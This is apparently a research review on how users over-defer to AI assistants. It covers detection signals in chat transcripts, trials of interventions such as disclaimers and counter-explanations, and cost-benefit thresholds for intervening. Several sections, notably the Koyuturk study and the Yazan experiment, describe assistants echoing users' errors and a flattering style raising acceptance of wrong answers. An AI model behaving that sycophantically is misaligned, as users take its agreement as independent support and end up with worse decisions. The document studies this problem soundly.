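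However, a dependent request isn't necessarily a bad sign. Of the students who asked before trying anything, 97% completed the exercise, compared with 67% of those who had struggled longest before asking. Barron and colleagues chose how to group the students who tried first partly because completion rates differed between the groups, so the gap may be exaggerated. Completing an exercise also doesn't prove that a student learned from it.

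The label also describes how a student asks for help, not how much weight she gives the reply. A student who doesn't know how to begin has no answer of her own to abandon, and asking for a first step may be the best thing she can do. TutorTrace could help a tutor decide when to encourage independent work, but it doesn't measure over-deference.

### Emotional reliance in companion chats

People who talk to an AI about their lives often say outright how they regard it. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed 114 chat histories that 110 adults had donated from Character.AI and Replika, two AI companion services. They left out histories that were only role-play. They define emotional overreliance as turning to an AI for emotional support in a way that becomes compulsive, exclusive or damaging to the user's autonomy. They looked for 14 behaviours related to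 it.

At least one of these behaviours appeared in 63.2% of the histories, but in only 9.8% of users' messages. The first figure is less alarming than it sounds because the most widespread behaviour was treating the AI as a genuine companion, which isn't necessarily excessive. Nguyen and colleagues stress that no single behaviour establishes harm. They found signs of harm connected with the AI, mostly negative emotions and dependency, in 12 histories (10.5%).

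The behaviour closest to over-deference in the study is "emotional deference", which means giving the AI real authority over an emotionally important judgment, such as whether a worry about a partner is overthinking. It appeared in 87 messages across 13 histories. Such questions may have no correct answer, so it is often impossible to say how much weight the AI's view deserved.

Three to five people coded each history. Their median agreement across the 14 behaviours was 0.73, on a scale similar to κ. Nguyen and colleagues then compared the coders' majority decisions with labels from three openly available language models. At least one set-up performed satisfactorily on 12 of the 14 behaviours. For emotional deference, the best F1 score, which reflects both false alarms and missed cases, was 0.931. The models missed every instance of the two rarest behaviours, one of which was saying that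 the AI makes talking to other people unnecessary.

These scores would be lower in ordinary use. Nguyen and colleagues tested the models on sets in which one message in five showed the behaviour, but emotional deference occurs in only about one user message in 146. Suppose the best detector finds 93.1% of real cases, and 93.1% of its flags in the test are correct. If its false-alarm rate stayed the same across all 12,726 user messages, it would flag 81 real cases and 218 false ones, so only 27% of its flags would be correct. That figure may be too low, because half of the negative examples in the test were deliberately difficult. If all the false alarms came from those examples, about two thirds of the flags would be correct. Either way, an assistant that reacted to every flag would often react to messages that showed no emotional deference.

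### Transcripts by the million

Companies that run assistants can study far more conversations than outside researchers can collect. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used Anthropic's model Claude to rate 1.5 million conversations people had with it in one week of December 2025. They looked for conversations that could disempower users by distorting their beliefs, replacing their moral judgments with the AI's, or taking over decisions that should express their own values.

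Each conversation was rated none, mild, moderate or severe for its potential to distort the user's beliefs, moral judgments and decisions. For decisions, asking whether to send a message right away counts as mild, a pattern of asking "what should I do" about significant matters is moderate, and handing over many decisions in different parts of life is severe. Severe potential was most common for beliefs, at 0.076% of conversations. The severe rates for moral judgments and decisions were lower, but above 0.01%. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and in less than 1% of those about software.

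Sharma and colleagues checked the labels against human ratings and found that over 95% were within one level. This is a loose standard on a four-level scale, because a classifier that labelled every conversation "mild" would be within one level whenever people rated the conversation none, mild or moderate. An earlier screening step also missed a little over 10% of the conversations with moderate or severe signs. The rates are therefore rough, as Sharma and colleagues acknowledge.

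They also don't measure how often users defer too much. Sharma and colleagues state that deference is neither harmful in itself nor proof of disempowerment. Their scheme also excludes much of what this report covers. For example, if a project manager puts the assistant's poor estimate of 60 hours into her plan, the scheme would probably treat the exchange as a technical conversation with no sign of disempowerment.

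The researchers also found signs that harm had happened, involving distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and actions in 0.018%. For example, some users sent a message the AI had written for them and came back to say they regretted it. Many people who regret following advice never tell the assistant, so these figures are probably too low.

Users' approval cannot replace such evidence. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a thumbs-up more often than average, as did those in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. An assistant that treated satisfaction as a sign of appropriate reliance would overlook some of the people who most need help.

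#### Whether users rework or question the output

*Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is more reassuring. Shao and colleagues studied 249,834 Claude conversations from April and May 2026 with Anthropic's analysis tool, which has Claude answer researchers' questions about each conversation and reports only totals. In every category of task, users most often adapted Claude's output substantially. They used it unchanged in 21% of conversations about trivial, reversible tasks and 13% of those with the highest stakes. On high-stakes tasks, 21% of users mainly asked for explanations or more detail. Shao and colleagues conclude that people mostly work actively with AI rather than passively deferring to it.

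The evidence that these labels are accurate is weak. For each question, the researchers compared Claude's labels with their own on ten conversations from a public dataset. Initial agreement was 56%, and they revised the instructions until it reached 100% on the same ten. This shows that the instructions could fit those conversations, but not how accurate the labels would be on others. Even a perfect score on ten new conversations could occur with a true accuracy of about 75%. Users can also ask a follow-up question and still wrongly agree, as those who asked about air on the moon did.

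Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) records whether users checked facts, questioned Claude's reasoning or pointed out missing context in 9,830 conversations with several exchanges. When Claude produced something like a document or an app, users gave more detailed instructions but were 3.7 percentage points less likely to check facts and 3.1 points less likely to question the reasoning.

Users may question a polished product less, which would be worrying. But Anthropic also points out that users can test an app by running it or show a draft to a colleague, and that accuracy matters less for some products than for others. Anthropic's index tracks only 11 of the 24 behaviours in its framework, because the other 13 happen outside the chat.

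#### How far to trust the labels

All these studies rely on a language model to interpret conversations. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that Claude will give a judgment about every conversation if the question demands one, even without any basis for it. For instance, if Claude is asked about users' attitudes to running, it might infer from a request for book recommendations that someone dislikes exercise. The remedy is to include an option such as "nothing notable".

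The tool's written summaries also tend towards the worst interpretation, and may describe ordinary agreement as "uncritical sycophancy". According to the appendix, Anthropic's original validation covered the topics of conversations but not judgments about the model's behaviour or users' emotions. According to Anthropic, a poorly worded question can also lead the tool to put conversations in misleading categories, and these errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the conversations behind the totals.

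These problems are more serious when judging one user than when surveying thousands. Random labelling errors have little effect on the difference between two large groups, but a single wrong label could lead an assistant to tell a careful user that she defers too much.

### Handing over work and handing over judgment

Transcripts show fairly well how much work a user gives the assistant, but this doesn't measure deference, because delegating a task is different from deferring to someone's judgment. A project manager who asks the assistant to write her whole plan but tells it to use her own figure of 40 hours has delegated nearly all the work without deferring on the estimate. Another manager may write every word of the plan himself and enter an estimate of 60 hours only because the assistant suggested it.

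Delegation can be a sign of expertise. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with the programming tool Claude Code. People typically made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. The more people knew about the subject, the more work Claude did for each instruction. A detector that treated short instructions followed by a lot of AI work as over-deference would tend to flag experts.

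Shao and colleagues found that users led the work in 72% of conversations, while the AI did it with little or no human input in 18%. The AI-led share was higher for some tasks, at 59% for making presentation slides and 53% for converting documents to another format. Few people would say that a user who lets an assistant convert a file is deferring too much.

Whether a user should check the assistant's work depends on how much effort checking takes and how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose a spreadsheet from the assistant has a 2% chance of containing an error, and ten minutes of checking would find it. If the error would take two hours to fix, skipping the check loses the user 2.4 minutes on average, so she is right to skip it. If it would take two eight-hour days to fix, the average loss is 19 minutes and she should check, though her messages to the assistant could be identical in both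 cases.

### What happens after the chat

The biggest gap in a transcript is that it doesn't show what the user does next. Shao and colleagues note that people may edit the output after the conversation ends, so they probably use it unchanged even less often than the labels suggest. A user who thanks the assistant and leaves may paste its answer into a report, compare it with three other sources or forget about it. Yazan and colleagues needed a browser extension to find out who checked a chatbot's answers, and the experiment with planted errors needed one to record pasting and editing.

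An assistant built into a code editor or word processor can record more of what the user does, such as whether she changes a suggestion, runs the code or accepts a paragraph within a second of it appearing. But it still can't record whether she compared a figure with her own experience before deciding to keep it.

Following users across conversations would help with some of this. Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation separately, which they name as a limitation because a later conversation may reveal whether someone acted on earlier advice. But if a user never mentions the subject again, the result might have been good or bad.

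Combining several weak signals helps only if they provide separate information. Suppose that 20% of users defer too much, and that 60% of them paste frequently, compared with 20% of everyone else. A user who pastes frequently then has a 43% chance of deferring too much. If she also edits little, and that signal has the same rates but is independent of the first within each group, the chance rises to 69%. But people in a hurry paste more and edit less, whatever they think of the assistant. If the two signals always occur together, the chance stays at 43%.

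The table brings together the main signals and what an assistant in an ordinary chat window could observe.

| Signal | What it may suggest | Innocent explanation | Can a chat assistant see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent copying with little editing | The user adopts the text without examining it | The text is good, or she edits it later | Only copying from the chat, if the software records it |
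| Asking before making any attempt | She has no view of her own to compare with the advice | She doesn't know how to begin, or has already thought about it | It sees the request, but not what came before |
| Switching to the assistant for every small step | She follows it item by item | She is transferring a long list accurately | It may see her leave and return, but not what she does elsewhere |
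| An objection followed by agreement | The assistant has talked her out of a sound doubt | The explanation was correct and she understood it | Yes, but not whether she checked it elsewhere |
| No questions about facts or reasoning | She accepts answers uncritically | She tests them outside the chat or already knows they are right | It sees that she asks nothing, but not whether she checks |
| Phrases such as "you know better than me" | She puts its judgment above her own | It does know more about this subject, or she is being polite | Yes |
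| Handing over a whole task | She may have stopped making decisions herself | She is an expert delegating routine work | It sees the request, but often not the stakes |
| Regret after following advice | She gave the advice too much weight | The advice was sound and she was unlucky | Only if she comes back and says so |

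## Trials of ways to reduce over-deference

An assistant that suspects over-deference could add a warning, reveal its doubts, slow the user down or ask her to explain her decision. Any of these might lead her to accept wrong advice less often, but she might also reject correct advice more often. A measure that only makes her more reluctant to take advice would harm her if the assistant is usually right, so a useful trial has to count both errors. In several of the trials below, at least half of the advice was wrong, which makes caution look more valuable than it would be with a good assistant.

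Much of this work builds on experiments by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, who in 2021 tested "cognitive forcing functions", interface features that make people think before they act on advice. Examples given by Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec in *Think Before You Accept* (2026) include delaying the AI's suggestion and showing it only when the user asks for it. Such features made people accept wrong advice less often, but *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) notes that they often also reduced usability and satisfaction.

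### Disclaimers, highlighting and unstated answers

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, gave 400 people two hard logic questions from a law-school admission test and asked them to estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. Participants answered each question alone, saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. One group saw plain advice. The others saw one of three variations:

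- a disclaimer reminding them to verify the information and adapt it to their problem
- red and pink highlighting on the words that the model had been least certain of when writing the advice
- an argument or calculation that pointed to an answer without stating it

The table covers the logic questions on which a participant's first answer differed from the advice. The last column, calculated from the other two, gives d′, the measure of how well people tell right advice from wrong.

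| Form of advice | Wrong advice accepted | Right advice rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 56% | 34% | 0.26 |
| With a disclaimer | 44% | 29% | 0.70 |
| With highlighting | 38% | 48% | 0.36 |
| Answer left unstated | 37% | 42% | 0.53 |

Only the disclaimer reduced both errors. The other two measures reduced acceptance of wrong advice more than the disclaimer did. Participants who saw them also rejected more correct advice, but that increase could be due to chance.

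Whether such a trade is worthwhile depends on how often the assistant is right when it disagrees with the user. If both errors are equally bad, highlighting helps only when the assistant is right in fewer than 56% of disagreements, and leaving the answer unstated helps only below about 70%. The real thresholds are lower, because people who reject wrong advice often keep a wrong answer of their own. The assistant was right in 71% of its disagreements with the earlier user who was right 70% of the time, so neither measure would help her.

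The disclaimer did not work as well on the jars. With it, participants fully adopted advice worse than their own estimate in 21% of cases, compared with 32% without it. But they also adopted better advice less often, in 39% of cases compared with 47%, though this difference could be due to chance. Highlighting made people less willing to adopt good advice in full, and they did so in only 30% of cases. When the advice left out the final calculation, many people ignored the advice, and the share who moved at all towards better advice fell from 91% to 67%.

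Bo and colleagues also warn that people may learn to ignore a disclaimer that appears under every answer. Tao and colleagues' experiment gives some reason to expect this. Their interface displayed the note "AI generated content can include mistakes", yet students who only had to accept or reject each suggestion accepted 65% of the flawed ones.

### Stated uncertainty, sources and explanations

Unlike a disclaimer, which applies equally to every answer, a statement of uncertainty can show the user which answers to doubt. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier experiments by Kim and colleagues on adding such statements, explanations or sources to a chatbot's answers. First-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure, but...", reduced reliance. Explanations increased it, while sources helped people reject wrong answers. Both made users less willing to ask follow-up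 questions.

Hedging helps people tell correct advice from incorrect advice only if the assistant hedges more when it is likely to be wrong. *Engaging with AI* (2025), which compared several interfaces for high-stakes decisions, reports that showing the AI's confidence helped people follow it more when it was right and less when it was wrong. Asking people to reflect on their own confidence made little difference. These results fit Guo and colleagues' view that people mostly need help seeing where the AI is likely to fail.

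Another approach is to hide the AI's answer so that people can't copy it. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) compared this with showing people the AI's two leading answers, on 122 low-confidence questions. People who saw the answers adopted the AI's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong, which the paper treats as evidence of overreliance. Others answered smaller parts of each question without seeing the AI's answers. They scored 25 percentage points lower than the first group on questions the AI had right, and there was no clear difference on questions it had wrong.

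### Asking users to justify their decisions

Tao and colleagues found a larger improvement in discrimination among students on a university data science course. Each student wrote a short research proposal and received eight suggestions from GPT-4.1 for revising it. The researchers had the model make four suggestions sound and four flawed. The flawed ones cited invented research, recommended irrelevant data, misinterpreted possible results or proposed an unsuitable structure. In the main comparison, 129 students accepted or rejected each suggestion separately. About half of them, chosen at random, also had to write a brief reason for each decision.

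Students who gave reasons accepted 41% of the flawed suggestions, compared with 65% for the others. They rejected 14% of the sound ones, compared with 19%, a difference that could easily be chance. These rates imply that d′ rose from 0.49 to 1.31, so the students had become better at telling sound suggestions from flawed ones, not just more reluctant to accept suggestions.

Many of the reasons were thin. Students accepted flawed suggestions because they were "worth adding" or "reasonable", and some gave the same reason, "Not really necessary", for rejecting every flawed suggestion. Requiring reasons may have worked partly by slowing students down, or by making them suspect that some suggestions were bad. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell from their experiment why it worked. A third group, which could accept all eight suggestions at once, did so 32% of the time. This was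 close to the 31% of students who accepted everything when deciding one suggestion at a time, so separating the decisions seems to have made little difference on its own.

Giving reasons also took longer. Among students who didn't accept everything, the median time for all eight decisions rose from about two minutes to five. An extra 22 seconds per suggestion is a minor delay when revising a proposal, but few people would tolerate it for every answer in a working day. The trial covered only one session, so it can't show whether students would keep giving reasons even this good.

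The kind of question may matter too. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), people looked for errors in AI-written plans and drafts, with different prompts to think critically. Those given the "Assumptions" prompt missed the fewest errors, and those given the "WhatIf" prompt missed the most. Zheng and colleagues also cite Danry and colleagues, who found that questions designed to make people reason about an AI's answer helped them recognise flawed claims.

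People may also need a reason to make the effort. Paying for accuracy made participants in Marcoccia and colleagues' study more careful, but their willingness to answer "I don't know" recovered only modestly and stayed far below its level without the AI.

### Clarifying questions

Many assistants already ask questions, but usually to find out what the user wants. Zheng and colleagues tested how such questions affect the way people treat the assistant's recommendation. They gave 180 people three everyday decisions each, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip to New York. Half received a recommendation immediately, and half first answered two questions about their preferences.

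Two of each participant's three recommendations broke a requirement stated in the task. For example, someone whose task required a lock within a week, and who had just said she wanted to install it herself, might get one that she could install but that would take two weeks to arrive. The recommendation could seem well suited to her because it matched her preference.

People who had answered questions accepted 52% of the faulty recommendations unchanged and 76% of the correct ones, compared with 39% and 61% for those who hadn't. These rates imply that d′, which measures how well people told correct recommendations from faulty ones, barely changed, from 0.56 to 0.66, so the main effect was to make people readier to accept any recommendation. Some of the extra acceptance was justified, because the assistant had matched these recommendations to people's preferences, while people who answered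 no questions got one of the possible options at random. But accepting a recommendation that missed a deadline was still a mistake, however well it matched their preferences.

The questions seem to have reassured people that there was less to check. Participants who answered them spent an average of 55 seconds reading a recommendation, compared with 81 seconds for the others, and reported less need to double-check. They also accepted 60% of faulty recommendations when the fault was in a part of the decision they had been asked about, compared with 43% when it was elsewhere. Their general trust in the assistant was no higher, so an assistant could not have detected the change from trust ratings.

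This complicates measuring deference by asking about the user's needs and opinions, because the assistant's questions could increase it. Tao and colleagues' requirement had a different effect, perhaps because it made students judge the advice after seeing it. Zheng and colleagues suggest following clarifying questions with a prompt to compare the answer with the original requirements, but they didn't test this.

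### Measures triggered by the user's trust

Measures applied to everyone also burden users who already use advice well. Earlier adaptive systems tailored their help to traits that researchers had measured beforehand, such as a person's tendency to over-rely or enjoyment of thinking. Srinivasan and Thomason instead had the AI respond to changes in trust during a session. Participants rated their trust out of 10 after each question, and that rating determined what happened on the next one.

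When trust was 4 or lower, the AI added an explanation supporting its answer. When trust was 9 or 10, it added a counter-explanation, with one or two reasons why its answer might be wrong. Each condition had 30 lay people answering science questions or 20 doctors making diagnoses.

When trust was high, counter-explanations reduced acceptance of wrong advice by 10% to 23%, depending on the task. Any increase in rejection of right advice was smaller than this reduction, because the sum of the two error rates also fell. When trust was low, supporting explanations reduced rejection of right advice by 13% to 31%.

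These results came from a simulated AI, but a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, produced similar ones. With the triggered explanations, acceptance of wrong advice at high trust fell from 56% to 42%, and rejection of right advice at low trust fell from 65% to 44%. In another experiment with the simulated AI, when people's trust was high, making them wait ten seconds before deciding also reduced their acceptance of wrong advice. When their trust was low, a message that the AI was "thinking" had little effect.

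#### Whether the trigger beat treating everyone alike

Doctors who saw supporting explanations on every question were less accurate than doctors who saw none. Constant counter-explanations helped less than triggered ones, and when the AI was overconfident, people with high trust did worse with constant counter-explanations than with none. Srinivasan and Thomason suggest that people pay less attention to counter-explanations that always appear.

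But people in the triggered groups also saw fewer explanations, which alone could explain the advantage. To separate the effect of timing from that of quantity, the researchers would have needed a group that saw the same number of explanations at random moments. They also didn't compare the triggered pause with a pause on every question. The explanations could also change people's later trust ratings, so the high-trust moments in one group may not be comparable with those in another. The improvements were smaller across all disagreements, including those at moderate trust, but nearly all were in the same direction.

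Two other trials did control for timing, but neither used a trigger based on deference. *Sensing What Surveys Miss* (2026) describes a system that offered help when a person's skin response and mouse movements suggested mental overload. Participants got 62% of answers right when help came at those moments, 55% when it came at random and 51% when the researchers deliberately mistimed it.

Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026), in *Who Thinks First?*, tested a chatbot that could write text for users only after they had done some work of their own. In a trial with 398 people, some participants wrote an essay on the four-day working week with a chatbot that gave only guidance until they had stated a position and at least one argument for it. In a comparison group, the chatbot could write text for each participant after the same delay as for a matched participant, regardless of their own progress.

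Afterwards, everyone judged eight AI-written passages, four of which contained an error, without help. The two groups identified errors about equally well, but those who had unlocked the feature through their own work were faster and better at classifying the errors. This is modest evidence that a responsive trigger works better than a delay alone. However, Su and colleagues recruited the comparison group later rather than assigning people at random. The passages also tested how well people judge AI text after writing an essay, not whether they had accepted wrong advice while writing it.

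An assistant in ordinary use would also lack Srinivasan and Thomason's trigger, because users don't rate their trust after every answer and the researchers' attempts to estimate trust did poorly. If half the high-trust flags were false, half the counter-explanations would go to users whose trust was not especially high, and some of them might then reject good advice.

### Asking for the user's view first

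A popular remedy is to ask for the user's own answer before showing the assistant's. This makes the user think and gives the assistant the initial estimate that most measures of deference require. Bo and colleagues note that this is already a form of cognitive forcing. All of their participants answered first, and those who saw plain advice still accepted it in 56% of the cases where it was wrong. Asking first may help, but much over-deference remains.

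It could also make some people's judgments worse. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2011), in *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions*, found that people used others' estimates better when they could form no opinion of their own. In the first of three experiments, 67 students estimated the calories in various foods. Half knew the food, gave their own estimate and then saw five estimates from other people. The other half knew the food only by a letter, such as "D", and saw six estimates from people who had known what it was.

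| | Students who knew the food | Students who didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Average error of the final estimate | 76.2 calories | 66.0 calories |
| Final estimate the same as the first one listed | 52.5% | 12.3% |
| Average confidence | 56% | 47% |

Students who knew the food saw their own estimate listed first and kept it more than half the time. Students who didn't know the food weighted the six estimates more evenly and were more accurate, though less confident. Both groups were less accurate than a plain average of the six, which had an error of about 55.

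A second experiment tested whether asking for an initial estimate had caused the problem. Students who knew the food saw six estimates without first giving their own. Their average error was 76.0, almost the same as before, while students who didn't know the food again did better, at 66.1. Knowing the food was enough to make people favour estimates close to their own view. If an assistant asks for an initial estimate, the request may therefore have little effect on users who already have an opinion, and more on those who would not otherwise have formed one.

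These results don't mean that users should suspend judgment when they consult a single assistant, because the students had several independent estimates whose errors partly cancelled. Someone with only one estimate and no knowledge of her own can do little but copy it. In Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel's data, a single estimate had an average error of 91.2, so copying one would have been less accurate than the estimates made by students who knew what the food was.

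The experiments show why a user's own opinion can either help or harm her. If she gives the advice too much weight, having her own view may reduce that weight to the right level. If she already discounts good advice, it may make her discount it more. Suppose that asking a user how long a job will take before showing her the assistant's estimate lowers the weight she gives that estimate from 0.75 to 0.40, and that their errors are independent. If her typical error is 10 hours and the assistant's is 15, her error variance falls by 46%. If the two typical errors are swapped, it rises by 38%.

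#### When the assistant sees the user's answer

Asking users for their own answer first can also affect the advice they receive. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) asked 60 people with little experience of chatbots to rank items by their importance for survival, discuss the ranking with GPT-4o and then submit a final version. For every four wrong items in a person's initial ranking, the assistant's ranking had about one extra wrong item. Users' final rankings also tended to be worse when the assistant repeated more of their errors.

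Difficult scenarios that mislead both the person and the assistant could explain some of this link. But language models are known to adapt to users' opinions, and copying would be especially harmful here. If the assistant moves its estimate towards the user's, she may take their agreement as independent support. The assistant could also mistake that agreement for evidence that she is accurate.

Koyuturk and colleagues tried to prevent this with training. All participants watched a video about chatbots' tendency to agree with users. One group then learned general prompting techniques, and the other learned to leave their assumptions out of prompts and ask for criticism. Compared with the general training, the specific training made the assistant less likely to put users' wrong items in the same positions as the users had, but it didn't reduce how many of those items the assistant repeated.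 Neither kind of training clearly improved people's final rankings. A simpler safeguard, which the researchers did not test, might be for the assistant to work out its own answer before it sees the user's.

### How an adviser's show of trust affects acceptance

An assistant that asks for the user's view also signals that her judgment matters, which can affect how she treats its advice. Haran and Weisel (2025), in *Trust is a two-way street*, examined this with human advisers in five studies of 1,599 people. In most of them, the adviser started with 10 points, worth money, and could send the participant either all 10 or just one. The experimenters tripled whatever the adviser sent, and the participant could later return some. Sending all 10 showed that the adviser trusted the participant to be fair. The adviser then gave advice on an unrelated task.

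In one experiment, 404 people estimated the average of 100 numbers after seeing 10 of them. Their adviser had seen either 20 or 5, so the optimal weight on the advice was 0.72 or 0.31. In both cases, people gave a trusting adviser's advice more weight than a distrustful one's. This brought them closer to the optimal weight when the adviser was better informed, though still below it. When the adviser was less informed, it made them over-defer, while people with a distrustful adviser were close to the optimum. The adviser's trust did not help people judge the quality of the advice.

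Part of the explanation is that people thought better of advisers who trusted them. In a later experiment, participants received the same advice over eight rounds, but on average they judged it accurate in 5.2 rounds when the adviser was trusting and 4.1 when the adviser was distrustful. A study in which employed professionals read about a senior colleague's advice suggested that people also wanted to return the adviser's trust.

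The later experiment suggests that distrust may affect advice-taking more than trust does. Participants gave an average weight of 0.65 to an adviser who had trusted them and 0.45 to one who had distrusted them. Other participants played the points game with one person and took advice from someone else, who had shown neither trust nor distrust. They gave that adviser a weight of about 0.60, so trust raised the weight by about 0.05 and distrust lowered it by about 0.15. The optimal weight was 0.83, so distrust made people's estimates worse.

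Haran and Weisel didn't test AI advisers, and a chatbot risks nothing by complimenting a user, unlike a person who hands over money. Still, a warm, emoji-filled style doubled the odds of accepting a wrong answer in Yazan and colleagues' experiment, so an assistant's manner can matter. Telling a user that her judgment is excellent, to encourage her to use it, might make her accept more of the assistant's advice, good or bad. Warning her that she relies on the assistant too much might make her reject more advice, including good advice, if she takes the warning as a sign of distrust. A specific remark, such as that the 60-hour estimate assumes two weeks of testing, gives her something to check without judging her.

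## When an assistant should act on a suspicion of over-deference

An assistant will rarely be certain that a user defers too much, so it has to decide how probable over-deference must be before it acts. Intervening when the user was relying on it sensibly wastes her time and may put her off good advice, but staying silent when she was deferring too much leaves her with an error it could have helped her avoid.

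### The threshold for acting

Let p be the probability that the user over-defers, C the cost of a needless intervention and B the benefit of a needed one. Intervening does more good than harm on average when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × C, which rearranges to

p > C / (C + B)

If the cost C and the benefit B are equal, the assistant should act only when over-deference is more likely than not. If B is nine times C, a probability above 10% is enough. In *When not to help*, Steyvers and Mayer (2025) credit Horvitz with introducing in 1999 the general approach of having an AI system weigh the benefits of intervening against the costs.

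Even a fairly accurate detector may not give the assistant a high p. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 10% of users over-defer and that a detector classifies 80% of them correctly, along with 80% of everyone else. Among 1,000 users:

- 100 over-defer, and the detector flags 80 of them.
- 900 don't over-defer, and the detector flags 180 of them.

Only 80 of the 260 flagged users, or 31%, over-defer. Most flags are wrong because users who rely on the assistant sensibly outnumber those who over-defer nine to one. The assistant should therefore act on a flag only if the benefit of a needed intervention is more than 2.25 times the harm of a needless one. Real detectors may do worse. If one caught half of the over-deferring users and wrongly flagged a fifth of the rest, roughly the rates that *TutorTrace* implied for dependent requests, only 22% of its flags would be right.

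A high p isn't enough to justify acting either. The user with a 78% chance of exceeding the optimal weight after 20 answers probably exceeded it by too little to matter, so B was close to zero.

### Stakes, reversibility and the cost of the step

Suppose that a step takes t minutes, that it saves an over-deferring user from a mistake with probability q, and that it makes a user who was relying sensibly drop sound advice with probability r. If either mistake costs L minutes, then

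C = t + rL

B = qL − t

The table applies this, with assumed values for t, q and r, to a user who has taken a figure from the assistant. In one case she puts the figure in a draft plan that she can correct next week, so she would lose an hour to a mistake. In the other she puts it in a fixed-price quote that she can't withdraw, and she would lose two eight-hour days.

| Step | t | q | r | Threshold for the draft plan | Threshold for the quote |
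|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A brief note on what is uncertain | 0.5 minutes | 10% | 1% | 17% | 10% |
| Asking for her reasons | 2 minutes | 20% | 3% | 28% | 14% |
| Withholding the answer until she has worked out her own | 15 minutes | 30% | 15% | 89% | 37% |

For a flagged user with a 31% chance of over-deferring, the note and the question are each justified for both the draft plan and the quote, but withholding the answer is not justified for either. Passing the threshold shows only that a step is better than taking none, so the assistant still has to choose between the note and the question. On these figures, the note saves slightly more time on the draft plan (0.9 minutes per flagged user, compared with 0.4 for the question), while the question saves more on the quote (37 minutes, compared with 22 for the note).

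As the stakes L grow, the time a step takes matters less and the threshold falls towards r / (q + r), which is 9% for the note and 33% for withholding. A step that makes many people reject good advice therefore needs fairly strong evidence no matter how high the stakes are. Delay can also cause harm, for example when someone asks how to treat a chemical burn.

### Advice over a long collaboration

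A needless intervention can also do harm later, because people stop listening to a system that interrupts them too often. Steyvers and Mayer model this problem for advice. Their simulated user makes a series of decisions, and before each one the AI either gives advice or withholds it. Without help, the user is always right in familiar situations and right 30% of the time in unfamiliar ones.

The user's engagement, θ, is the probability that she follows the advice she gets. Advice she didn't need reduces θ by 30%. Making a mistake, or getting advice that prevents one, raises θ by 30% of its distance from 1. Three needless pieces of advice in a row reduce a fully engaged user's θ from 1 to 0.34. If she then gets advice in an unfamiliar situation, she has a 54% chance of being right, compared with 100% if she were still fully engaged.

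The AI can observe how familiar the situation is and whether each decision was right, but it has to infer θ. It then looks several decisions ahead and picks the action with the best expected results. In an illustrative run of 100 decisions, 91% were correct when the AI planned this way, 85% when it always gave advice, and 77% when it never did. The advantage over constant advice was smaller in Steyvers and Mayer's wider set of simulations, where the same user parameters gave 86.6% with planning and 83.6% with constant advice. The advantage disappeared when the user was right only 80% of the time in familiar situations, because the best policy was then to always give advice.

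Steyvers and Mayer assume that the AI's advice is free of error, so following it is never a mistake and over-deference can't occur in their model. The planner withholds advice to keep the user willing to follow it later, not to stop her from following it too much. They haven't yet tested the model on people.

Their account of engagement might also apply to warnings about over-deference. If it did, the share of warnings a user heeded would settle at the share she needed, where the gains from needed warnings balance the losses from needless ones. A user who needed 31% of her warnings would heed about 31% of them, so even a needed warning would do, on average, less than a third of the good it could. An assistant that counted only the half minute it takes to read a note would underestimate the harm from false alarms, because they would also make the user less likely to heed the warnings she needed.

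### What developers say they want

The threshold rule doesn't specify what counts as a cost or a benefit, but two leading developers have published views on this. One is Anthropic, whose *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) states that Claude should not flatter people or encourage excessive reliance on itself when this isn't in their genuine interest. Anthropic considers reliance acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn how to write it.

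The case is different if the person has said they want to improve their own abilities, or if Claude can reasonably infer that depending on it is bad for them. When someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support. Askell and colleagues also treat unhelpfulness as a real downside, never as a safe default.

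OpenAI revised its equivalent document, the Model Spec, in October 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the guidance now has five organising values, including human agency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

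*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that a model which privately decides what someone "really" wants is substituting its own judgment for theirs and risks paternalism. OpenAI wants its model, GPT, to consider how the user might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences or a chance to think more carefully. If a user is about to send an angry email, GPT can say that she might regret it, but it should not treat its prediction of what she would eventually decide as a decision she has already made.

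Anthropic and OpenAI both appeal to what people would think on reflection, but they use it differently. Anthropic uses it to test whether reliance is acceptable, so Claude has to judge what the person would endorse. In the OpenAI passage, the model should support people's reflection, and OpenAI limits what the model may do with its own guess about what they would conclude.

Suppose a user has said she wants to get better at estimating jobs but keeps asking the assistant for figures. Anthropic's text gives Claude a reason to see this reliance as a problem, and Claude might ask for her own estimate first. Under the OpenAI passage, GPT could remind her of her goal but shouldn't assume that she would rather practise. The two models might well do the same thing, since Askell and colleagues also want Claude to respect users' right to make decisions within their own lives.

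Neither text defines excessive reliance by comparing the user's accuracy with the model's, or specifies how sure the model should be before acting. But Anthropic's test fits over-deference on questions of fact quite well, because a user who wants an accurate estimate would not, on reflection, endorse giving advice a weight of 0.75 when it should get 0.31.

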